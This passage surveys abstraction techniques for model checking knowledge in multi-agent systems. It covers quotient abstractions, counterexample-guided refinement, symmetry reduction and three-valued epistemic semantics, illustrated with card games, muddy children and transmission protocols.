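Here recack means that the sender has received an acknowledgement. To check the formula for one value d0, Cohen and colleagues merge all the other values into a single value, "not d0". The quotient is the ordinary bit transmission protocol, with d0 and "not d0" in place of 0 and 1. A model checker can easily confirm the formula for this small system, and the preservation theorem then shows that it is true for d0 in the large system. Since d0 could be any value, this one check proves the formula for every value and every choice of D.

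If all the values were merged into one, the atom val = d0 would have different truth values at merged states, so the quotient would drop it and the formula could no longer be stated. This specification is about knowledge of the data, so the abstraction can't discard the data entirely, as engineers often do when they verify only the order of messages.

### Two ways to lose knowledge

A quotient can make an agent seem ignorant of something that the real agent knows. There are two ways this can happen.

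**Spurious runs can add points.** In the small system from the earlier sections, merging environment states 1 and 2 creates the spurious run A, B, C, which makes C = {3} reachable. The agent has only one local state and cannot tell C from A = {0}, so it seems not to know that x ≠ 3, although the real agent always knows this. The agent's local state has not changed, so the loss comes entirely from merging environment states.

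Merging local states can remove an agent's knowledge even when it adds no spurious runs. Suppose a lamp is either always on or always off, and the agent's local state is "light" or "dark" accordingly. The system has two points, (light, on) and (dark, off), and the agent always knows whether the lamp is on. If we merge "light" with "dark", the quotient still has two reachable states, one for each real point, and no spurious runs. But the agent's local state is now the same in both, so the agent no longer knows whether the lamp is on.

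The abstract card game loses knowledge through blurring. An anonymous reviewer suggested this formula to Cohen and colleagues:

onlyred_B → AF K_B win_B.

It means that if B starts with only red cards, she will eventually know that she has won. This is true of the real game, because B remembers every move and can work out the score. In the abstract game, she has no memory, and her local state at the end is always an empty hand, so she cannot tell a win from a loss, even when she knew at the start that she would win.

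Every abstract game corresponds to a real one, so spurious runs do not cause this failure. Whenever both players play the same colour, one can choose numbers that give the required player the higher card. Checking whether a suspicious run is real would therefore not reveal what went wrong.

Letting each player remember how many rounds she has won does not repair the abstraction, because it creates spurious runs. When both players play red, B's abstract evolution function allows her win count to rise or stay the same, and the score keeper's allows the point to go to either player. The quotient simplifies each agent separately, so B's count need not match the score keeper's record. In one abstract run, B counts nine wins while the score keeper records eight wins for A and one for B. B therefore still cannot know that she has won.

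A better choice is to let B remember how many times her red card has met a black card. The colours alone decide those rounds, so her count and the official score cannot conflict. If B starts with nine red cards, this count is at least eight at the end, and B has won in every abstract run with such a count, so the formula is true of the quotient. Finding a suitable count took some thought about the game. Between 2010 and 2012, researchers began to use counterexamples to automate the removal of spurious points.

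### Why "does not know" does not carry over

Spurious runs and blurring both make K_i φ harder to satisfy. If an ACTLK formula K_i φ is true in the quotient, the real agent knows φ. If it is false in the quotient, the real agent may or may not know φ, so the truth of ¬K_i φ in the quotient proves nothing about the real agent.

The card game shows this clearly:

| Claim | Formula | Real game | Abstract game |
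|---|---|---|---|
| With only red cards, B knows at the start that she will win | onlyred_B → K_B AF win_B | true | true |
| With only red cards, B eventually knows that she has won | onlyred_B → AF K_B win_B | true | false |
| B never knows that she has won | AG ¬K_B win_B | false | true |

The claim in the last row is false in the original game but true in the abstract one. Suppose, in a security application, that the lamp is a secret bit and the agent is a spy who can read it. After we merge the spy's two local states, the formula "the spy never learns the bit" is true of the quotient, even though the real spy knows the bit from the start. A checker that applied this result to the real system would wrongly certify the bit as secret.

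Merging more states makes the problem worse. If an abstraction merges all of an agent's local states into one, the agent knows only what is true at every reachable state, so most claims about its ignorance are true in the abstract model. A poor abstraction can therefore lead to a false proof that an agent is ignorant of something, whereas it can only cause a proof of knowledge to fail.

The preservation theorem avoids this error because ACTLK allows negation only before atoms. This restriction also excludes claims of knowledge about ignorance, such as "the sender knows that the spy does not know the bit".

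Dechesne and colleagues could prove the ignorance of unregistered viewers because their Kripke model already lists every state that counts as a possibility. In an interpreted system, only reachable states count. The agent in the small system has the same local state at x = 0 and x = 3, but adding a must link from A to C on that basis would wrongly prove that the agent doesn't know x ≠ 3. The agent does know this, because the real system never reaches 3. A must link is safe only if some real run reaches a suitable state in the target cell, and an over-approximation cannot guarantee this. Three-valued semantics that can return "false" for knowledge in interpreted systems followed in 2015 and 2016.

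### Symmetry reduction

A system with interchangeable agents can be made smaller without losing or adding any knowledge. *A symmetry reduction technique for model checking temporal-epistemic logic* (Cohen, Dam and colleagues, 2009) does this by removing initial states that differ from a remaining one only in which agent has which local state.

In the muddy children puzzle, any combination of children may be muddy, so n children give 2^n initial states. But all the children follow the same rules, so a run that starts with only child 1 muddy is the same as one that starts with only child 2 muddy, except that the two children have swapped places. We therefore need only one initial state for each possible number of muddy children, which makes n + 1.

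Simply deleting the other states would give the children too much knowledge. Suppose nobody is muddy and the father has not yet spoken. Child 1 sees only clean foreheads, but she cannot rule out that she is muddy. If the reduced system keeps the state where only child 2 is muddy and drops the one where only child 1 is muddy, child 1 seems to know that she is clean. In general, anything true in every remaining initial state would become common knowledge at the start.

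Cohen and colleagues prevent this by changing the truth condition for knowledge, using an idea from the philosopher David Lewis's counterpart theory of 1968. Let π be a permitted exchange of agents, and let π(φ) be the formula φ with the agents' names exchanged in the same way. The new condition is:

K_i φ is true at g if and only if π(φ) is true at g′ for every remaining point g′ and every permitted π such that g ~_i π⁻¹(g′).

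Here π⁻¹(g′) is the state obtained by undoing the exchange in g′. In the example, undoing the exchange of child 1 and child 2 turns the state where only child 2 is muddy into the missing state where only child 1 is. Child 1 cannot distinguish the missing state from the present one, so the checker must still consider it. It determines whether child 1 is clean in the missing state by checking whether child 2 is clean in the state it kept. Child 2 is muddy there, so child 1 does not know that she herself is clean.

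With this condition, the reduced system satisfies the same CTLK formulas as the original, including formulas about what an agent does not know. The theorem holds because the permitted exchanges restore exactly the points that the reduction removed.

The method mainly requires that each permitted exchange be a symmetry of the system, leaving the set of initial states and the global transition relation unchanged, and that it turn the formula into an equivalent one. In the dining cryptographers protocol, "no cryptographer ever learns that a particular other cryptographer paid" meets the second requirement because it covers every pair. "Cryptographer 1 never learns that cryptographer 2 paid" fails it, since moving everyone one seat along produces a claim about cryptographers 2 and 3. An engineer can often find the system's symmetries by comparing the agents' protocols and evolution functions,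 without constructing every transition.

Cohen and colleagues implemented the method in MCMAS and used it to verify this anonymity claim. The cryptographers sit in a circle, so the researchers used only rotations as symmetries and kept the initial states in which either cryptographer 1 or nobody paid. With 14 cryptographers, this reduced the number of states from 737,280 to 98,304 and the time from 302 seconds to 9. With 13, the time fell only from 35 seconds to 16. For the muddy children, any exchange of agents is a symmetry. With 16 children, checking that they answer their father truthfully took 37 seconds with the reduction and 2,082 without it.

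Symmetry reduction would help much less with the card game. The red cards are not interchangeable, because each one beats all those with lower numbers. Only the two players could change places, so the reduction could at best halve the number of reachable states.

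## Using counterexamples to refine an abstraction for knowledge, 2011 to 2013

The quotient that Cohen and colleagues construct can prove that an agent knows something, but when the proof fails, the user has to work out which merged states to separate. For temporal claims, the CEGAR loop does this automatically by testing the run on which the formula fails. Claims about knowledge need a more elaborate test, because a run up to the present point does not show what else the agent considers possible.

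### Two runs that end in the same local state

K_i φ is false at a point g if φ is false at some point h that agent i cannot distinguish from g. Both points have to be reachable, so a counterexample to AG K_i φ, "agent i always knows φ", has four parts:

- a run from an initial state to g, the present point;
- a run from an initial state to h;
- the same local state of agent i at g and at h;
- the falsity of φ at h.

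In the bit transmission protocol, for instance, the receiver does not know whether its acknowledgement has arrived, because its local state is "got 0" at the end of both a run where the channel delivers the acknowledgement and a run where the channel loses it.

The two runs may start in different initial states, and under the observational reading of "knows" they may also differ in length. If the agent had a clock, the runs would have to be equally long. If it had perfect recall, its observations in the two runs would have to match at every step.

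Counterexamples to nested knowledge need more runs. If K_i K_j φ is false at g, then i cannot distinguish g from some point h, and j cannot distinguish h from some point k where φ is false. The counterexample therefore has three runs, one to each point, and two pairs of matching local states. Each further knowledge operator adds another run.

Formulas with "or" make the counterexample branch. To refute "K_i p or K_j q" at g, we need one point where p is false that i cannot distinguish from g, and another where q is false that j cannot distinguish from g. Koleini, Ritter and Ryan (2014), in *Verification of agent knowledge in dynamic access control policies*, describe these counterexamples as trees with two kinds of edge, one for steps of the system and one for indistinguishability. Whenever an indistinguishability edge leads to a new point, the tree needs a separate run from an initial state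 to show that the point is reachable.

### Testing both runs together

Suppose an abstract counterexample passes through the cells S_0, …, S_m on its first run and T_0, …, T_n on its second. It is real if there are concrete states g_0, …, g_m and h_0, …, h_n such that

1. g_0 is initial, each g_k is in S_k, and the system can step from each g_k to the next;
2. h_0 is initial, each h_k is in T_k, and the system can step from each h_k to the next;
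3. agent i has the same local state in g_m and h_n.

If φ contains only atoms that the abstraction has kept, it is false at every state in T_n, so the test needs no further condition. For a finite system, all three conditions can be written as one Boolean formula, and a satisfiability solver can determine whether any choice of states makes it true. If one does, those states are a real counterexample; otherwise, the abstract counterexample is spurious.

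Conditions 1 and 2 have no variables in common, and only condition 3 connects them. The test can therefore fail in exactly three ways, each requiring a different split: the first run is spurious, the second run is spurious, or both are real but always end in different local states of the agent.

The small system from the earlier sections illustrates the first two. Its variable x starts at 0 and changes by the steps 0 → 1, 1 → 0, 2 → 3 and 3 → 3, and its only agent observes nothing. The abstract system has the cells A = {0}, B = {1, 2} and C = {3}.

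In the concrete system, the claim that the agent knows x = 3 whenever x = 3 is true, because x never becomes 3. The claim fails in the abstract system, where the run A, B, C leads to a point with x = 3 that the agent cannot distinguish from the initial point, where x = 0. Of the two runs in this counterexample, A, B, C is spurious, and the other, which consists of the initial state alone, is real. As in ordinary CEGAR, the remedy is to split the cell where the concrete run gets stuck, which here means splitting B into {1} and {2}.

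For the claim that the agent knows at the start that x ≠ 3, the first run is just the initial state and the second is A, B, C. Condition 2 requires h_0 = 0 and h_2 = 3, with h_1 either 1 or 2. The step from 0 is possible only if h_1 = 1, and the step to 3 only if h_1 = 2, so the conditions are unsatisfiable. The remedy is again to split B into {1} and {2}. No abstract run then reaches C, so the agent knows that x ≠ 3. Testing only the first run would have missed the fault, because it is on the second run, which the system is not taking.

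The third way needs a different kind of split. In the lamp example, the abstraction merges the agent's local states "light" and "dark", so the claim "whenever the lamp is on, the agent knows it" fails. Both runs of the counterexample are real, since each consists of one initial state, but the agent's concrete local state is "light" in one and "dark" in the other. Neither run has a faulty step to remove, so we have to split the agent's abstract local state. In general, the split must separate the local states in which the first run can end from those in which the second can end.

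The same failure occurs in the abstract card game, where player B seems not to know at the end that she has won. Both runs of the counterexample correspond to real games, but B remembers different moves in them. Splitting her final local state by the number of rounds she has won separates the two runs but also creates the spurious runs described in the previous section. The next counterexample then has a spurious second run, so one repair can make a different kind of repair necessary.

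### A spurious tree with real branches

For a branching counterexample, it is not enough to test each branch separately. Koleini and colleagues show this with the formula

AG(p → (K_a p ∨ AG q)),

which means that whenever p is true, either agent a knows p or q will stay true for ever. In their abstract system, the formula fails at a cell that contains two concrete states. From one of them, q can become false, but the agent knows p there. In the other, the agent does not know p, but q stays true for ever. Each branch of the counterexample is real for one of the two states, yet neither state supports both branches, and the formula is true of the concrete system.

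To detect this, Koleini and colleagues follow each branch forwards through the concrete system, keeping the set of states that are still possible. They then work backwards from the end to discard states from which the branch cannot be completed. Each node gets one set from every branch through it. If no state is in all of a node's sets, the tree is spurious.

Koleini and colleagues state that this test is exact, but it can accept a spurious tree that branches at two levels. Suppose the root has branches to a leaf L and a node N, and N has two further branches. The root's cell contains the initial states a and a′. State a can step to L and to two states in N's cell, each of which can complete only one of N's branches. State a′ cannot step to L, but it can step to a state b that completes both of N's branches. State a then remains in the root's set and b remains in N's set. Because neither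 set is empty, the tree passes the test, even though a cannot step to b. This error causes a false alarm, not a false proof of knowledge.

Using a single satisfiability problem avoids the error. The problem has one variable for the state at each node, and each edge constrains the variables at both of its ends, so a solution must satisfy the constraints across the whole tree at once.

### Automating the abstraction

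Cohen and colleagues named automation as their next step. Francesco Russo, a member of the group, took it up in his doctoral thesis at Imperial College London and received his degree in 2012. He wrote two tools that automatically turn a system written in ISPL, the input language of the model checker MCMAS, into a smaller ISPL system that MCMAS can check directly. One merges values of a variable, as in the protocol example where all messages except d0 become "not d0". The other replaces a group of variables with one new variable and works out which values it needs. For instance, it could replace two counters with a variable that records which counter is higher. Russo tried both tools on several multi-agent examples and judged the results good.

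Zhou, Sun and Liu (2011), in *Abstraction for model checking multi-agent systems*, compute the cells of the abstraction from the formula being checked. They merge global states, whereas Cohen and colleagues merge each agent's local states separately. The abstract system still simulates the concrete one, so universal formulas that hold in the abstract system also hold in the concrete one. If the check fails, an algorithm generates a tree-like counterexample, which the method reduces to paths and loops that ordinary CEGAR can already test. The test result guides the refinement.

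Zhou and colleagues illustrate their method with the card game, which Cohen and colleagues had reduced to about 5 million reachable states. Zhou and colleagues' first abstraction has 3 states. It has 4 after one refinement and 19 after sixteen. The comparison somewhat favours the newer method, because an abstraction computed for one formula can drop everything irrelevant to that formula, while the 5 million states still record the exact score and how many cards of each colour the players hold. But it does show that a single formula may depend on very little of the game.

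Their measurements on the dining cryptographers protocol are more informative about running time:

| Cryptographers | Concrete states | Time (s) | Abstract states | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 0.09 | 4 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 198 | 0.37 | 6 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 1,032 | 3.93 | 8 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 11,275 | 27.02 | 11 | 6.48 |

With three cryptographers, abstraction makes the check slower. With ten, it reduces the number of states by 99.9% but the running time by only about three quarters. Checking eleven states takes almost no time, so most of the 6.48 seconds presumably goes into building the abstract system. All of these systems are also small enough for a model checker to handle without abstraction.

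### A reviewer's identity

Koleini and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2013, built a complete refinement loop for access control policies, the rules for who may read or change which data. Their main example is a conference where committee members review each other's papers. Every member can see how many papers each reviewer has. Alice can also see which papers Bob is reviewing, except for any she wrote herself. If Bob has five papers and Alice can see only four, she can infer that the fifth is hers.

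Two earlier policy checkers, RW and PoliVer, miss this leak because they assume an agent knows only what it has read or, in RW's case, changed itself. Koleini and colleagues translate the policy into an interpreted system, where knowledge includes whatever follows from the agent's local state. The first abstraction keeps only the atoms in the specification and hides the rest, so it treats states that differ only in hidden atoms as one state. MCMAS checks the abstract system, and the tool tests any counterexample against the concrete system.

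If the counterexample is spurious, the tool makes some hidden atoms visible again. To choose them, it writes a formula for each of the two sets of states it has to separate. It rewrites one formula as a conjunction of clauses, looks for a clause that contradicts the other formula, and restores the atoms in that clause. The researchers recommend the shortest such clause, since fewer atoms mean fewer new cells. In the lamp example, the clause would be the single atom "light". Restoring an atom can refine more than necessary, because it splits every cell in which the atom varies, not just the one that caused the failure.

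One test question was whether an author always knows who is reviewing her paper once every paper has a reviewer. MCMAS took 6,546 seconds to answer this on the full system. Abstraction with twelve rounds of refinement cut the time to 174 seconds, and the largest abstract system needed 98 Boolean variables, compared with 180 for the full system.

### What the loop guarantees, and what it costs

On a finite system, the refinement loop always ends, as it does for temporal claims. In the worst case, it ends only when the abstract system is the same as the concrete one, so the user goes through every round of refinement and still has to check the full system.

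The refinement loop may run forever on an infinite system. Suppose a variable n ranges over all the integers, starts at 0 and increases by 2 at every step, and the agent observes nothing. The agent knows that n ≠ 1, because n is always even. An abstraction based on the atom n = 1 has two cells, {1} and everything else. The second cell has a step to the first, because −1 steps to 1, so the agent appears not to know that n ≠ 1. This counterexample is spurious, and the loop might remove it by putting −1 in its own cell. But −3 steps to −1, so the next counterexample is one step longer, and the one after that involves −5. Splitting the integers into even and odd would immediately show that the agent knows n ≠ 1, but the counterexamples don't force the loop to make that split.

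Comparing runs also takes more computation than testing one. A counterexample with a single knowledge operator can double the number of variables in the satisfiability question, and each nested operator adds the variables of another run. Many abstract runs may also lead to the same cell. If the model checker supplies only one and it is spurious, another might still be real, in which case the loop refines the abstraction unnecessarily and the real counterexample appears in a later round. Koleini and colleagues describe how to combine all the abstract runs to the cell if the model checker can list them, but a large abstract system may have a great many.

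In the experiments by Koleini and colleagues, generating the concrete model, building the abstract models, calling MCMAS and testing counterexamples took up a high percentage of the running time, while checking the final abstract system usually took less than a hundredth of a second. The tool would therefore fail before refinement began if a system's concrete model were too large to generate. The automatic refinement also covers only safety properties, whose counterexamples are finite. They expect that it could handle counterexamples with loops by unfolding them, as ordinary CEGAR does, but did not develop this.

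### Looking for a leak

The conference organisers would want to verify that an author never learns who is reviewing her paper. This is a claim of ignorance, so it lies outside ACTLK, and the preservation theorem does not apply if the claim is true in the abstract system. The loop can still refute it. The claim is false in the abstract system if some abstract run reaches a point where the author knows who the reviewer is. Knowledge of a plain fact carries over to the concrete system, so the tool only has to check that the run exists there. If it does, the concrete system has the same leak, however coarse the abstraction.

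If the claim is true in the abstract system, there is no counterexample to guide the refinement. Koleini and colleagues therefore have the user choose which hidden atoms of the author's local state to restore before checking again. After seven refinements, this procedure found a sequence of actions in the conference system that reveals the reviewer. It took 148 seconds, compared with 6,577 on the full system.

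The procedure stops when it finds a real leak or when no part of the agent's local state remains hidden. Stopping for the second reason does not prove that the agent is ignorant, because the rest of the system may still be too coarse. The agent in the small system has only one local state, so the procedure has nothing to restore. With 1 and 2 merged, the claim that the agent does not know x ≠ 3 is true at the start, and the procedure would stop there with the wrong answer.

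## Three-valued knowledge, 2015 and 2016, and when "does not know" may be concluded

To show that an agent does not know φ, we need a witness: a second point that the agent cannot distinguish from the present one, and where φ is false. On the concrete system, a model checker can simply look for one. On an abstract system it finds cells, and a cell proves ignorance only if it contains a concrete state that

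- some real run reaches;
- gives the agent exactly the local state it has at the present point;
- makes φ false.

If φ is ff at the cell, every state in it meets the third requirement but can still fail the first or second. In the small system, with the cells A = {0}, B = {1, 2} and C = {3}, C fails the first requirement as a witness against K(x ≠ 3) because no real run reaches 3. In the lamp example, the point where the lamp is off fails the second requirement because the agent's concrete local state there is "dark", not "light".

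The counterexample tests of 2011 to 2013 search for a witness for one present point. Assigning ff to a cell requires more, because the value must be correct for every reachable state in the cell, and each of those states may need its own witness.

Three papers from 2015 and 2016, all co-written by Alessio Lomuscio, give different rules for when a three-valued checker may return ff for K_i φ. Their rules for tt are much more similar, requiring φ to be tt at every cell that the agent might be unable to rule out.

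### Counting only the present point

Lomuscio and Michaliszyn (2015), in *Verifying Multi-Agent Systems by Model Checking Three-valued Abstractions*, use the strictest rule:

- K_i φ is tt at s if φ is tt at every reachable state where agent i has the same local state as at s.
- K_i φ is ff at s if φ is ff at s itself.
- Otherwise K_i φ is uu.

They considered the more usual rule, which makes K_i φ ff if φ is ff at some indistinguishable state, but rejected it because ff would then not carry over from the abstract system to the concrete one, as C and the lamp both show. Their own rule avoids the problem because it uses only the present point to assign ff. Whatever an agent knows is true, so if φ is false at the present point, the agent does not know it. The present point therefore serves as the witness and automatically meets the first two requirements.

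The rest of their construction resembles the quotient of Cohen and colleagues, except that it keeps atoms whose values differ between merged states and gives them the value uu, instead of dropping them. Only local states with the same available actions can share a cell, so any joint action possible at one state in a cell is possible at all of them. This lets the checker prove existential claims without must steps. If φ is tt at every cell the joint action could lead to, every concrete state in the present cell has a step to a state where φ is true.

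The specification language, ATLK, includes all of CTLK and adds operators for what a group of agents may be able to bring about. Lomuscio and Michaliszyn prove that if an ATLK formula is tt or ff at a cell, it has that value at every reachable concrete state in the cell, and that this value agrees with ordinary two-valued truth. The theorem does not restrict negation, so it also covers the formulas that ACTLK excludes. In the small system, K(x ≠ 3) is now uu at A, where a two-valued check would have returned "false".

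However, being allowed to check a formula is not the same as being able to prove it. Under this rule K_i q is ff exactly where q is ff, so the verdict conveys nothing about the agent. The four claims that the first section placed outside ACTLK fare as follows, with q and "act" as atoms:

| Claim | Formula | When it is tt |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever the agent knows q, it acts | AG(K_i q → act) | at every reachable cell, q is ff or "act" is tt |
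| The agent does not know q | ¬K_i q | q is ff at the present cell |
| The agent never learns q | AG ¬K_i q | q is ff at every reachable cell |
| The agent may come to know q | EF K_i q | some choice of joint actions is sure to lead to a cell where K_i q is tt |

The last row is a real gain, because EF K_i q combines an existential claim with a universal one. In the first three rows, the checker can prove the claim only by proving a statement that does not mention the agent's knowledge.

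If something is true but an agent does not know it, the value of "the agent knows it" is therefore always undefined. Lomuscio and Michaliszyn give an example with two agents who each choose one of two actions at every step. The atom q is true if their latest choices matched. Agent 1's local state records whether they matched, while agent 2 has only one local state. At the start, q is true, but agent 2 does not know it, because it cannot distinguish the start from a reachable state where q is false. K_2 q is still uu there, because q is true. This is the concrete system, with no states merged, so no refinement can improve the answer.

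The loss is even greater for claims of secrecy. "The spy does not know whether the bit is 1" means that the spy knows neither q nor ¬q. For this to be tt, K q and K ¬q must both be ff, which would require q and ¬q to both be ff at the same cell. That is impossible, so the rule can refute such a claim but never prove it. When a spy's two local states were merged, the two-valued quotient wrongly made "the spy never learns the bit" true, whereas this rule gives uu. On the unmerged system it gives ff, which is correct because the spy does learn the bit.

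For each part of the formula, the algorithm computes the set of states where that part is tt and the set where it is ff. For K_i φ, it copies the ff set from φ. It finds the tt set as MCMAS does, but starts from the states where φ is not tt instead of those where φ is false. The temporal and group operators need repeated passes, but never more than there are states, so the total time is polynomial in the number of states.

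This polynomial-time bound depends on a weak notion of strategy, in which an agent may choose different actions at two points it cannot tell apart. If the agent must choose the same action at both, the problem becomes Δ₂ᵖ-complete, and no polynomial-time method is known for such problems. The bound would hold even without the strict rule for ff, since searching for indistinguishable states also takes polynomial time.

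### A 32-bit message

Lomuscio and Michaliszyn try their method on a version of the bit transmission protocol in which the sender has to deliver 32 bits. At each step the sender sends a message of the form "bit i is v", which the channel delivers or drops. If the message arrives, the receiver writes v in position i of its buffer. Once the buffer is full, the receiver sends acknowledgements. The sender has one local state for each of the 2^32 possible 32-bit strings, one for "delivered", and one for an internal error, which it enters if it sends a wrong bit. The receiver has 3^32 local states, because each position can hold 0, 1 or nothing. Lomuscio and Michaliszyn estimate that about 10^19 states are reachable, which they consider too many for the model checkers of the time.

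The method builds the first abstraction automatically from the formula. It merges all the actions of any agent that the formula does not mention, then all local states that have the same available actions and agree on the formula's atoms. For three formulas, this gives:

| Claim | States in the first abstraction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the sender's bit i is v, the sender and the channel may be able to bring it about that the receiver knows that bit i of its buffer is v | 4 | tt |
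| The channel may be able to prevent the acknowledgement forever | 2 | tt |
| The sender and the channel may be able to get the message acknowledged | 2 | uu |

The third formula is undefined because the merged states do not record which bits have arrived, so nothing guarantees that the receiver will ever send an acknowledgement. Refinement then splits one of the two abstract states into all its concrete states. The formula becomes tt, but the refined system has only 2^32 − 1 fewer states than the concrete one, a reduction of about one state in four billion. Lomuscio and Michaliszyn state that no smaller abstraction would decide the formula. They conclude that the method settled questions about a model too large for any model checker. The method does reduce the problem to a tiny system for the first two formulas, but the refined system for the third is also too large to check, so that answer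 rests on an argument made by hand.

The example also tests knowledge very little. Only the first formula has a knowledge operator, and it concerns the receiver's knowledge of its own buffer. The buffer is part of the receiver's local state, so "the receiver knows that bit i of its buffer is v" is true exactly when bit i is v. Deleting the operator would not change the formula's truth value at any state.

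In the protocol as Lomuscio and Michaliszyn define it, the receiver cannot come to know the sender's bit, because the sender may send a wrong bit and the receiver's buffer looks the same either way. The claim that the sender and the channel may be able to make the receiver know the bit is therefore false, but their rule leaves it undefined, even on the full system. If the sender's bit is v at the start, the receiver does not know this true fact, so the rule cannot return ff for K_R there.

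### Must links between cells

*Verification of Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction against ATLK Specifications* (Lomuscio and Michaliszyn, 2016) presents a tool built on the same rule and explains that the technique needs such a strong condition to be sound. That is true of an abstraction that keeps no information about which cells contain real points, but with such information, weaker conditions are also sound.

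Gonzalez, Griesmayer and Lomuscio (2015), in *Verification of GSM-based Artifact-centric Systems by Predicate Abstraction*, study business workflows whose participants each see only part of the data. They give each agent two kinds of link between cells, as Dechesne and colleagues had done for Kripke models:

- Two cells have a may link if some state in one is indistinguishable from some state in the other, or if a chain of such links connects them.
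- Two cells have a must link if every state in each of them is indistinguishable from some state in the other.

K_i φ is tt at a cell if φ is tt at every cell linked to it by a may link. It is ff if φ is ff at the cell itself, as in the previous rule, or at a cell linked to it by a must link.

The chains in the first definition ensure that abstract indistinguishability is an equivalence relation, so the usual axioms for knowledge still hold. They also cost some verdicts. One of the paper's illustrations has two variables x and y, each 0 or 1, and an agent that sees only y. The predicates x = 1 and x > y divide the four states, written (x, y), into the cells

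{(0, 0), (0, 1)}, {(1, 0)} and {(1, 1)}.

If both variables are 1, the agent sees that y = 1 and so knows that x > y is false. Without chains, {(1, 1)} has may links only to itself and to {(0, 0), (0, 1)}, and x > y is ff at both, so the checker would find that the agent knows x > y is false. But the agent cannot distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 0), so a chain also connects {(1, 1)} to {(1, 0)}, where x > y is tt. This makes the agent's knowledge undefined, although the agent can never confuse (1, 1) with (1, 0).

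A must link ensures that every state in the present cell has an indistinguishable partner in the other cell. The partner must also be reachable, so by definition a cell may contain only reachable concrete states. With this restriction the rule is sound. In the small system, C would not exist and B would contain only 1. K(x ≠ 3) would then correctly evaluate to tt at A, and K(x = 0) to ff.

But this requires knowing which states are reachable before building the cells, and model checkers merge states largely because finding all the reachable ones takes too much computation. Working out the cells and links from the predicates alone would bring back C, and K(x ≠ 3) would again wrongly get the verdict ff at A.

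### Ordering local states by information

Belardinelli and Lomuscio base their rule on how much information each local state contains. They order each agent's local states so that l ≤ l′ means the agent has at least as much information in l′ as in l. In their version of the muddy children puzzle, a child may be unable to see some of the others, and her local state records each other child as clean, muddy or unknown. Replacing an "unknown" with "clean" or "muddy" gives a local state with more information.

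The order determines both kinds of link:

- Agent i has a may link from s to s′ if, in some reachable state, it has at least as much information as in s and at least as much as in s′.
- It has a must link from s to s′ if it has at most as much information in s′ as in s.

The first condition means that the information in s and s′ can be combined without contradiction. K_i φ is tt at s if φ is tt at every reachable state to which i has a may link, ff if φ is ff at some reachable state to which i has a must link, and uu otherwise.

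Suppose child 1 sees that child 2 is muddy and has no information about child 3. She knows that if child 2 is taking part, child 2 is muddy, because no state that fits what she sees has child 2 clean. Whether she knows the same about child 3 is undefined. A may link leads to a state where child 3 is taking part and clean, so the answer is not tt. The must links lead only to states where child 3 is still unknown, which counts in the model as not taking part. The conditional is trivially true there, so the answer is not ff either.

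Belardinelli and Lomuscio call a system standard when every atom is true or false at every state and no local state has more information than another. In such a system, an agent's may links and must links both connect exactly those states where its local state is the same. They prove that the three-valued semantics then gives every formula in their logic the same value as the ordinary semantics. K_2 q in the matching game would therefore be ff at the start, as it should be.

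They criticise Lomuscio and Michaliszyn's semantics for lacking this property, and argue that results about the three-valued semantics therefore do not immediately transfer to the ordinary one. Lomuscio and Michaliszyn proved that definite verdicts do transfer, but their semantics does not guarantee that enough refinement will produce one.

To build an abstract system, Belardinelli and Lomuscio choose a cover for each agent, which is a collection of possibly overlapping sets that together contain all of the agent's local states. Each set is an abstract local state, and a smaller set gives more information because it leaves fewer possibilities open. An abstract global state consists of one set for each agent, including the environment. As in existential abstraction, there is a step from one abstract global state to another whenever some concrete state represented by the first has a step to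 some concrete state represented by the second.

Suppose an agent's sensor shows a number from 1 to 4, and the cover consists of {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and {4}. The agent has a must link from a state where its set is {1, 2} to any state where its set is {1, 2, 3}, since whatever the sensor shows in the first state, it could also show in the second. There is no must link back, because the sensor might be showing 3, which is not in {1, 2}. In general, a must link requires the first set to be contained in the second, so that the agent's exact local state, whichever it is, belongs to both.

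### Admissibility

Even so, a real run may not reach the witness. The agent's local state may belong to the other set but never occur together with the other agents' states there. Belardinelli and Lomuscio therefore require the abstraction to be admissible, meaning that any two concrete global states in the same abstract global state must be reachable from each other.

Admissibility excludes spurious points because it ensures that every concrete state in a reachable abstract state is itself reachable. The proof is by induction on the number of abstract steps. An initial abstract state contains at least one concrete initial state, so by admissibility every concrete state in it is reachable. Suppose every concrete state in some abstract state S is reachable, and there is an abstract step from S to T. Then some concrete state in S has a step to some concrete state in T. The first is reachable,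 so the second is too, and by admissibility so is every other concrete state in T.

A must link to T therefore guarantees a real witness. At any concrete point in the current abstract state, the agent's local state belongs to the agent's set in T, so T contains a concrete global state where the agent has the same local state. This global state is reachable, and if φ is ff at T, then φ is false there. Belardinelli and Lomuscio use this argument to prove that both tt and ff carry over from an admissible abstraction to the concrete system for every formula in their logic.

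The abstraction of the small system with cells A, B and C is not admissible. B contains 1 and 2, but a run from 1 can only visit 0 and 1, and a run from 2 goes to 3 and stays there. If we applied the rule anyway, C would be reachable through B, and the agent would have a must link from A to C, where x ≠ 3 is ff. The checker would then wrongly report that the agent does not know x ≠ 3.

The admissibility condition also rules out the merging in the lamp example. After we merge "light" with "dark", the abstract state for "lamp on" contains both (light, on) and (dark, on). The state (dark, on) never occurs, and no run leads to it from (light, on). Without the condition, we would wrongly conclude from the rule that the agent does not know the lamp is on.

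To see the rule give a correct proof of ignorance, change the steps of the small system to a ring:

0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 0.

Every state is now reachable from every other, so merging 1 with 2 is admissible. K(x ≠ 3) is still ff at A, but this is now correct, because x does become 3 and the agent cannot tell when.

Belardinelli and Lomuscio conjecture that admissibility holds in most cases of interest, but say the question needs further study. It fails in some important cases. In the transmission protocol with a large set of messages, Cohen and colleagues merged all messages except d0. The message never changes during a run, so states with different messages are not reachable from each other, and the abstraction is not admissible. Their abstraction of the card game, which merges different deals, is not admissible either. The same difficulty arises whenever something is fixed at the start, such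 as a key, a password or who paid for dinner, and the abstraction merges its possible values.

Admissibility is stronger than a proof of ignorance needs. It is enough that every reachable state in the present cell has a reachable witness in the other cell. The merged transmission protocol meets this condition for the familiar claim that the receiver does not know whether its acknowledgement has arrived. Whatever message d the receiver has, its local state is "got d" both on a run where the acknowledgement has arrived and on one where it has not. This ignorance therefore carries over from the abstract protocol to the real one, although Belardinelli and Lomuscio's theorem does not apply.

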